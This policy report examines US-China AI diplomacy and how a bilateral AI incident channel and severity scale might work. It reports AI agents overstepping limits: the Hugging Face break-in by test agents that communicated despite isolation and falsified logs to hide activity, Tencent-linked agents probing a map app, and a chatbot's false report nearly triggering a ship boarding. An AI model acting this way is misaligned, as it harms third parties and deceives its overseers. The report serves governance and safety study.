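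Both teams worked quietly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to discuss these questions directly. In private meetings, experts can try out ideas without officials having to defend them. But the teams have not published minutes, so outsiders rely on participants' accounts of what the teams achieved.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists instead of security experts. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the first in England in October 2023, and meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai followed. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power by undue means, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do these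 things.

These red lines are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed to, but the signatories, who come from several countries, do not represent any government. Scientists who attend such meetings tend to be worried about AI already, so their agreement is a poor guide to what officials would accept.

A third channel is close to official on the Chinese side. The Communist Party's international department runs a dialogue with representatives of American political parties, business and research institutes. The two sides met in Beijing on 12 November 2026. The next day Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told the American participants that the two countries should talk more about technology and AI, and objected to treating such subjects too readily as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

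### Talks between governments

The table lists the official meetings at which AI came up, and what each produced on the subject.

| Date and place | Who led | What came out on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Joe Biden; Xi Jinping | Support for official talks |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Tarun Chhabra (White House) and Seth Center (State Department); Yang Tao (foreign ministry) | Separate summaries, no joint text |
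| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden; Xi | Matching statements on human control of nuclear use |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Donald Trump; Xi | A remark by Xi about prospects for cooperation |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trump; Xi | Agreement to start official talks, according to press reports |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Scott Bessent (treasury secretary); He Lifeng (vice premier) | Brief press statements |
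| 25–26 September 2026, Washington | Trump; Xi | Parallel announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump; Xi | Chinese reports of Xi's call for human control, but no text on military decisions |
| 27 November 2026, place not announced | Not announced | No known report that the session took place |

A month before the Woodside meeting, Kissinger and Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI in private around the summit. Six months after the meeting, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva and compared their approaches to AI risks. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Chinese officials said in August 2024 that a second round would follow at a suitable time, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

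No official AI talks took place in 2025. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first under Trump's administration. But Scott Bessent and He Lifeng had begun regular trade consultations in May 2025, which later became the venue for the AI talks. Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan that October mainly produced a trade truce, but according to China's summary, Xi also named AI, alongside telephone fraud and infectious disease, as a promising field for cooperation.

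At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. Two months later the governments still had not settled the dates, participants or agenda, according to Reuters sources cited by Quartz (2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, described "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the summit as a whole, in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing promoted a doctrine.

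The talks finally took place on 20 September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called the talks the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. Later announcements of a "next" round count from this meeting and exclude the Geneva talks.

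Bessent called the day "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Outsiders can't learn from either phrase what was said. In November, the commerce ministry used almost exactly the second phrase to describe talks on farm trade, but that time it also named the topics.

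The talks led within a week to the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, which the two governments announced after Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent had focused on creating the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments' texts do not require either side to disclose anything about its models, tests or armed forces.

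Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even this much cooperation might be close to the most the two countries could manage. He argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is difficult because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expected talks to help each government understand the risks. The narrow scope of the September texts is consistent with his view, though one summit is little evidence of where the limit lies.

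### Did the November session take place?

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks. Before the Beijing summit, Singer had recommended something close to the exchange on testing. If the exchange happens, it will be the first time the two governments have agreed to tell each other how they test frontier models.

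The date of 27 November comes from a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It says that both governments had formally confirmed the date and that their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants, but it quotes no confirmation from either government. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column Caixin published on 24 November, still carried a note saying only that the next round was due that month.

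Neither government is known to have published an account of the AI session, and no known press report confirms that it took place. By contrast, China's commerce ministry described the farm talks the day after they ended in Beijing on 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two sides may have postponed the AI session, or they may have met and chosen to say nothing before their leaders did.

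Relations had worsened that week. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China, and that Beijing reserved the right to respond. Nothing published links the tariffs to the AI talks. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. This would be their fourth meeting of the year and an obvious occasion to announce any result of the AI talks.

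### From the experts to the presidents

Human control of nuclear weapons is the idea most likely to have passed from unofficial talks into an official text. By early 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that people must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the commitment in their summaries of the meeting.

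The order of events is right, and the experts' view cannot have been invented afterwards, because Brookings published it months before the summit. But the American government had adopted the principle much earlier. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

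The idea may even have moved from officials to experts. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 review, before he led the American team in the Track II dialogue, so he would already have known the American position in detail.

The wording of the Lima statement suggests slightly more influence from the experts than from the American policy. The American policy covered actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out, while the experts and the presidents mentioned only the decision itself. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data, reports forty incoming missiles, and leaves a president six minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, even if nobody had time to check the warning. The American policy would also require a person to be involved in producing the warning.

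The presidents' statement is therefore closer to the experts' wording than to the Pentagon's. But officials could easily have arrived at the same words on their own, since negotiators who cannot agree on a broad commitment often keep the part they dispute least.

Washington already held the view, so the open question is why Beijing accepted it. Only two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse an international document with the broader American language. Chinese experts may have told their government that it would give up little by making a narrower promise and that the Americans were sincere. Fu Ying's career and CISS's standing make this plausible, but no published document or interview shows that it happened.

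The experts' other suggestions offer a rough check on their influence. In 2024 Brookings recommended that the governments discuss human oversight of military AI, threats to infrastructure and public safety, and AI-generated disinformation. By December 2026 the governments had agreed in writing only on human control of nuclear decisions. The incident channel might cover an attack on a power grid, but neither government has said so, and neither announcement mentions disinformation. The officials seem to have taken up the suggestions they already favored. The evidence supports the claim that Track II made the Lima statement easier to write, but not that it caused the statement.

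The nuclear statement has one possible successor, the Shenzhen understanding, which would extend human involvement from nuclear weapons to other military operations, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Unlike the statement, the understanding is not in writing.

### Why are treasury and trade officials in charge?

The Geneva delegations came mainly from foreign policy and national security offices. In 2026 the talks moved to Bessent and He, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended the consultations in New York, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行* (2026). This change greatly raised the rank of the participants. Yang Tao headed a foreign ministry department, while He is a vice premier and Politburo member. Bessent is a cabinet secretary who travels with the president.

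Bessent and He also already knew each other and had a working procedure. After eight rounds of talks on tariffs and minerals, each had some idea of what the other could deliver. A new AI body would have had to build that familiarity and procedure from nothing, as the Geneva talks had begun to do before they lapsed. The New York meeting quickly led to an announcement, which suggests that the arrangement helped.

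George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the two governments may want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. He considered AI and chip controls much more contentious. If he is right, progress on soybeans could make the AI talks easier, provided the same officials handle both.

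A quarrel over trade could also stop the AI talks. China's commerce ministry said the follow-up to September would take place within the trade consultations, and the truce that supports them expires on 10 January 2027. Either side could also make cooperation on AI conditional on getting something else, even when both wanted safety talks for their own sake. A Chinese negotiator might refuse to discuss testing until Washington relaxes its chip rules, or an American might offer a safety meeting in return for minerals.

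Finance and trade officials also lack authority over most of what *The Age of AI* says rivals should explain. Bessent can describe how the administration wants companies to test a model, but neither he nor the Chinese commerce ministry commands forces or sets the rules for when software may select a target. Officials on each side could pass questions to their defence ministries, but neither government has announced an arrangement for this.

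### What the militaries discuss

The two armed forces meet separately. Their oldest regular forum, set up under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, is where officers discuss encounters between ships and aircraft. Global Times (2026) reports meetings in Hawaii on 28–29 May 2026 and in Shanghai on 18–20 November. Officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for safe encounters, discussed possible improvements, and chose topics for 2027.

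A second body, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid misjudgment. Senior officers also meet. In the late summer General Yang Zhibin, who leads the Chinese command responsible for the area around Taiwan, took a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada, where it met American representatives.

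The accounts in Global Times don't mention AI, but they come from the Chinese side, and officers may have discussed it without saying so publicly. Still, the timing is odd, because officers from both navies were meeting in Shanghai to discuss how to avoid accidents on the same day that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The crisis group had met two weeks before. Either body could have started to define what "involved" means for a drone or a warning system.

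Because civilians lead Bessent's dialogue, there is a gap between it and the maritime officers' talks. If an American drone boat unexpectedly changed course and hit a Chinese patrol ship, the maritime officers would ask whether the boat had followed the rules for encounters. Questions about whether the navigation model had failed, and whether other boats used it, would belong in Bessent's dialogue. Neither group would have the whole explanation unless someone brought them together.

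Politics could also disrupt military talks on AI. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China has been willing to suspend military talks over political disputes. It cancelled the maritime meetings and other defence talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only after Biden and Xi met at Woodside more than a year later. Trade talks can fail over tariffs and military talks over Taiwan, so if both covered AI, the two channels would not always fail at the same time.

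### The wider forums

China has long wanted the United Nations to lead on AI. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked whether Beijing was changing its position, since the new bilateral arrangement looked closer to the American preference for narrow talks on safety and warnings. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not say which would take priority if the two conflicted.

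In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. The American resolution, adopted in March, concerns safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, adopted in July, concerns helping poorer countries develop AI. Both cover civilian uses. In December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views but did not restrict any weapon.

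In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI, both limited to non-military uses. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. A panel that includes American and Chinese scientists could still give both countries a common account of the risks of non-military AI.

The main forum on military AI outside the UN is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits that began in The Hague. Its documents are voluntary. The American government also has its own declaration on military AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed.

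| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

Of the REAIM texts, the one that both the United States and China accepted was the vaguest. About sixty countries supported the Seoul blueprint, but China would not endorse its broad language on nuclear decisions. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Without their participation, the document gives neither country information about what the other is doing.

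China still supports multilateral rules for military AI. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site citing the South China Morning Post. The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit and is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines China wants to buy. The statement also covers export controls, so China is discussing AI safety alongside access to chips with the Netherlands as well as with Washington.

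## How would an AI incident channel have to work?

The September announcements each included one sentence on the AI incident channel, and neither government has since said that it is ready to use. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was operational. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details.

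A warning from Washington to Beijing would be the last step in a longer process. First, a company has to notice that something went wrong, work out that its own model was responsible, and tell an official, who then has to decide that Beijing should know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

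### From the company to the other government

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the event | Companies monitor their own models | Companies monitor their own models, under rules on tracing and loss of control |
| It reports to its government | No federal duty, but some state laws | A duty to report serious network incidents, written mainly for the victim |
| Officials judge how serious it is | A small federal testing centre | Several agencies share the task |
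| An office sends a message | No office named | No office named |
| The other side authenticates it and answers | No published procedure | No published procedure |

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. A bill on incident reporting and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act had both stalled in Congress by then. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadline.

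Some states have passed their own reporting laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027. A state office would still have to pass the report to a federal agency before anyone could warn Beijing.

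Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules sort incidents into four grades. They mainly concern the operator whose network is damaged, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its model had broken into someone else's network abroad.

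A government that receives a report also needs people who can judge it. The main US federal testing centre, in the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $15 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, though it tests American models too.

In China the problem is coordination. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, shares oversight of AI with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the economic planning commission and other bodies. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's strongest models or inspect its logs. A CAC official could order a company to explain an incident but might not be able to tell whether the explanation was right.

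When Lee and Hedlin wrote in October, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force was developing ways for the government to receive reports of AI-related breaches and attacks. Gizmodo reported that Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Force. The Force is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. Congress is not known to have passed a reporting law since October. By October, China had sent officials from the CAC and the planning commission to laboratories to discuss holding back the most advanced models, but it is not known to have created a single office for AI incidents.

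### Who picks up the phone?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the governments' public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent leads the talks, but the Treasury is an odd place for engineers who have to read computer logs at any hour. The State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre for arms-control notices, which grew out of the 1987 nuclear risk reduction centre. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has more of the technical knowledge, but *Hackeri cu legături în China ar fi compromis rețele sensibile ale CIA* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that it has lost staff and has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years.

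Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry wants to keep the follow-up within the trade consultations. That would tie the incident channel to the subject the two governments quarrel about most. On 1 December the same ministry told Washington to stop its "malicious smearing" of China after the US warned companies that do business there, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. But Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent kept at least one dispute, over chip controls, out of the alert system when he proposed it in September.

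The duty officer who receives a message has to know that it is real. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so the two offices would need to exchange codes in advance and preferably communicate in writing. They would also need equipment that keeps working if an AI agent has disrupted ordinary networks. The duty officer should be able to confirm receipt within minutes without asking for approval. A full answer will take longer because someone with political authority has to approve it, and past calls between Washington and Beijing have usually failed for lack of that approval.

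### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 crew aboard. The two presidents had shared a direct telephone line since 1998, but American diplomats in Beijing spent much of the day trying to reach officials who did not answer. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, did not get a meeting at the foreign ministry until that evening. China held the crew for 11 days.

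The usual explanation is that no Chinese official wanted to speak before the leadership had agreed on a position. The leaders were also relying on local commanders, who had reasons to blame the American pilot. A duty officer allowed to say "we have your message and are checking on the crew" would have helped, even if he could say nothing more.

The 2023 balloon incident was a different kind of failure. A Chinese balloon entered American airspace near Alaska on 28 January, and the Pentagon announced on 2 February that it was tracking the balloon. The next day Beijing expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American fighters shot it down on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defense ministry later said that Washington had not created a proper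 atmosphere for talks between the two militaries.

In this case the Chinese military knew who was calling and chose not to speak. If the balloon really had drifted off course, Beijing could also have said so before Americans saw it overhead, when its explanation would have been easier to believe. If an AI company lost track of its agents, its government would be in much the same position, because a warning would be more believable if it came before the other country discovered the agents.

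Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the military hotline had "rung in an empty room" when Americans tried it. Chinese officials object that a crisis line makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so may encourage them to do it. That reasoning applies less to laboratory accidents, which neither side wants to make more common.

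Some calls did get through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to tell him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. The two men had known each other for years, and their staffs arranged the calls. The calls are evidence that a familiar counterpart can be reassuring, but they provide little evidence of how quickly a stranger could get an answer.

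### Accident, attack or near miss?

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defines an incident as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The published announcements do not define the term.

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do real damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. An agent that accessed the hospital's files without authorisation but did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

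A low threshold would produce many messages. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. At July's rate, the offices would exchange about ten messages a day if every case were reportable, about one a day if one in ten were, and about three a month if one in a hundred were. The real traffic would be lighter, because many of these cases would not concern either China or the United States.

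Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also speaking to VOA, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction is useful for deciding how to respond but poor for deciding whether to send a message, because nobody may know in the first hours which of the two occurred. The offices could first classify an incident by its effects, such as which system an agent entered and whether that system still worked. They would record the cause separately and could leave it as "unknown" until an investigation ended.

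Near misses are harder to settle. Wang cites a CNN report of 18 September that, in the spring, during the conflict with Iran, analysts at the US military's special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realized the report was baseless. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Wang notes that Bessent proposed the channel two days after the story appeared, but neither government has connected the two.

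Chan's threshold would exclude the episode because nobody was hurt. Yet it is close to the danger that worried Kissinger, a machine's mistake that sends armed people towards a rival. Washington would have had good reasons not to report it at the time, since a report would have revealed to Beijing which ships American forces were watching and how near they came to boarding one. A yearly review could cover such cases and reveal less, because each side would describe the kind of error and how it was caught but would not identify the ship.

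### A scale borrowed from nuclear power

The nuclear industry has used a common scale for accidents since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear Event Scale, or INES, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), with 0 for events of no safety significance. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7, and Three Mile Island is rated level 5.

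A country rates its own event on three criteria: how much it harmed people and the environment, how badly it damaged the barriers that contain radiation inside the plant, and how many of the plant's layers of protection failed. The highest of the three becomes the event's rating. A near miss, in which only layers of protection failed, can be rated no higher than level 3. For example, a 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, which disabled safety systems but released no radiation, is rated 3.

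The agency asks governments to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours and accepts that early ratings will be wrong. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised the rating to 5 six days later and to 7 a month after the accident. INES does not cover deliberate attacks, so rating an event does not require deciding who is to blame.

An AI scale on the same plan might look like this:

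| Level | Example | Message to the other government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent breaks a rule, and a safeguard stops it | None |
| 1 | An agent gets out of its test environment but enters no one else's systems | In a periodic summary |
| 2 | An agent enters an outside company's systems without permission and does little damage | Within 24 hours, between technical offices |
| 3 | An agent enters a hospital, power grid or government network without disrupting it, or several safeguards fail at once | Within a few hours |
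| 4 | An AI system kills someone or shuts down an essential service | At once, with ministers informed |
| 5 | An AI system interferes with nuclear command, or does spreading damage that nobody can stop | At once, to the leaders |

Triolo's threshold would fall at level 2 and Chan's at level 4. Level 5 follows Sisson's view that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. The cargo ship case would be rated level 3 because a person caught the error at the last safeguard. Level 3 would be the highest rating for a near miss, as it is in INES.

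The nuclear comparison has limits. Radiation can be measured, and engineers know roughly what a damaged reactor can do next, whereas the seriousness of an AI incident may depend on what the system would have done with more time. A government could also underrate its own incidents to avoid having to report them. INES is open to the same abuse, but a neighbour with a radiation detector can dispute a rating. The victim of an AI intrusion can often show that it happened but not who was responsible.

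Lee and Hedlin suggest a simpler scale as a possible template, from Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It labels models green, yellow or red. A developer may publish a green model in full, must release a yellow one in stages or under controlled access, and must hold back a red one until a review. The colours are assigned before release and grade what a model could do, so they would complement a scale for incidents. For instance, a government might treat any escape by a red model as one level more serious.

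### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage give the main dates. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical case in which the target was a similar platform in China.

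| Date | What happened | What Washington could truthfully have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents carry out the attack | Nothing, since nobody had traced it to OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having noticed the break-in, makes it public | That it did not know who was responsible and was asking American companies |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | That an American company's agents had probably done it during a test, and that the company was trying to stop them |
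| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | How many agents took part, and what they seem to have been trying to do |

If OpenAI had told the government immediately and a message had been due within 24 hours of OpenAI's finding, Beijing would have received it by 21 July, ten days after the attack began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have given OpenAI until 23 July, had that law been in force and covered the case. California's 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August.

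California's law might not have applied. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke the deception. VOA, citing Reuters, reports the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI was testing hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception does not apply because the test was not designed to provoke deception. Another lawyer could reply that the deception did not make a catastrophe much more likely.

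On the scale above, the break-in would have been at least a 2 and could have been a 3. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Officials could not have known those numbers on 20 July, so they would have had to send a provisional rating and correct it later, as Japan did after Fukushima.

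They would also have had to be careful about motive. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Calling the attack harmless curiosity in a July message would have been a guess, even if it later turned out to be close. They could more safely have written, "We have no evidence that any government agency directed it," provided that someone had asked the agencies.

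Timing is a further difficulty, because a Chinese platform would have had to report a serious intrusion within hours, so Beijing might have known about the attack up to a week before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. The first use of the channel would then have been a question from the victim. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Bessent has described each side warning the other about its own models. A useful channel would also let the injured side ask about an attack and oblige the other side to start investigating.

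### Silence and denial

Companies have good reasons not to look too hard for incidents, because reporting one may lose them customers and expose them to lawsuits or new rules. Chan said in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they already struggle to establish abroad. In October 2026 outside investigators reported that a fleet of agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent said only after this report that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other companies' models. It added that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

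The case also shows that "its models" is unclear in an agreement between governments. If a Chinese company tests an American model and the model gets loose, either government could say that the other should report it. A developer that has published a model's weights may not know who is running the model. A workable rule would give the duty to report to the government of whoever is operating the system, since the operator is the one who can shut it down.

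Aviation has dealt with reluctance to report by protecting people who report. NASA collects accounts of near misses from American pilots and removes their names, and a pilot who files one promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has proposed aviation-style safety standards and mandatory incident reporting for AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. His support suggests that the idea is not simply American, though he was speaking at a conference in Hong Kong and not for the government.

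Governments face the same temptation. Suppose that admitting an incident would do a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being caught after keeping quiet would do 10. Silence then carries less expected harm whenever the chance of being caught is below one in five. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. AI incidents leave less obvious traces abroad, so a government is more likely to get away with hiding one.

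A government could also lie. In early December, American officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China had probably broken into CIA and FBI systems, and had used an advanced AI hacking tool, according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation, saying that China opposes hacking and that others use cybersecurity to smear it, according to Dumitrescu. The denial alone doesn't show whether the accusation is true. If it is true, this was espionage, and no government will report its own spying on a channel meant for accidents.

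Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance that a break-in by American agents was deliberate at 30 percent. The analyst expects Washington to send an accident notice within a day after 80 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one after 20 percent of attacks. A notice would then lower the analyst's estimate to about 10 percent, and a day without one would raise it to about 63 percent. Once a channel exists, therefore, silence becomes evidence of guilt. But OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to find out that its agents were probably responsible, so a silence with an innocent cause would have alarmed the analyst. An early message saying only "we are looking into it" would reduce that danger.

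If Washington sent false notices as readily as true ones, the analyst's estimate would stay at 30 percent after a notice arrived. So a notice's value depends on details the other side can check. Washington could give the times at which the agents were active and some of the internet addresses they used, which the victim could compare with its own records. It could also announce when the company would switch the agents off, and Beijing could watch whether the activity stopped. A state carrying out an attack could fake these things only by giving up the operation.

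Such details can reveal what a model can do or how a company monitors it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short list of facts that every message must contain, so that nobody has to decide in a crisis which secrets to release. They could also promise not to use a report in public or as grounds for sanctions, much as American and Soviet officials kept their complaints about arms treaties private.

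The United States and Russia tried a related arrangement in 2013, when they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia knew the message was genuine but continued to deny interfering. A channel for preventing accidents could not make it admit to something it had done on purpose.

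### Making the line routine

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. Their commentary comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from growing.

Regular use would help most with the kind of failure that occurred in 2001. Monthly test calls could expose the problem before a crisis. If the desk in one capital misses one call in five, there is a 93 percent chance that it will miss at least one of twelve test calls. Regular messages would also show each side how the other words minor reports, so an unusual message would stand out. Officers at the nuclear risk reduction centres, for example, handle so many ordinary notices that a real warning would go to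 people who already know the procedure.

Chan has suggested starting with "selective sharing", as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports. The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. They could begin with the Hugging Face reports and the Tencent case. The two offices would rate both incidents separately and then compare ratings, without revealing anything new about either incident. If one office rated the break-in a 1 and the other a 4, they would learn that their thresholds differ.

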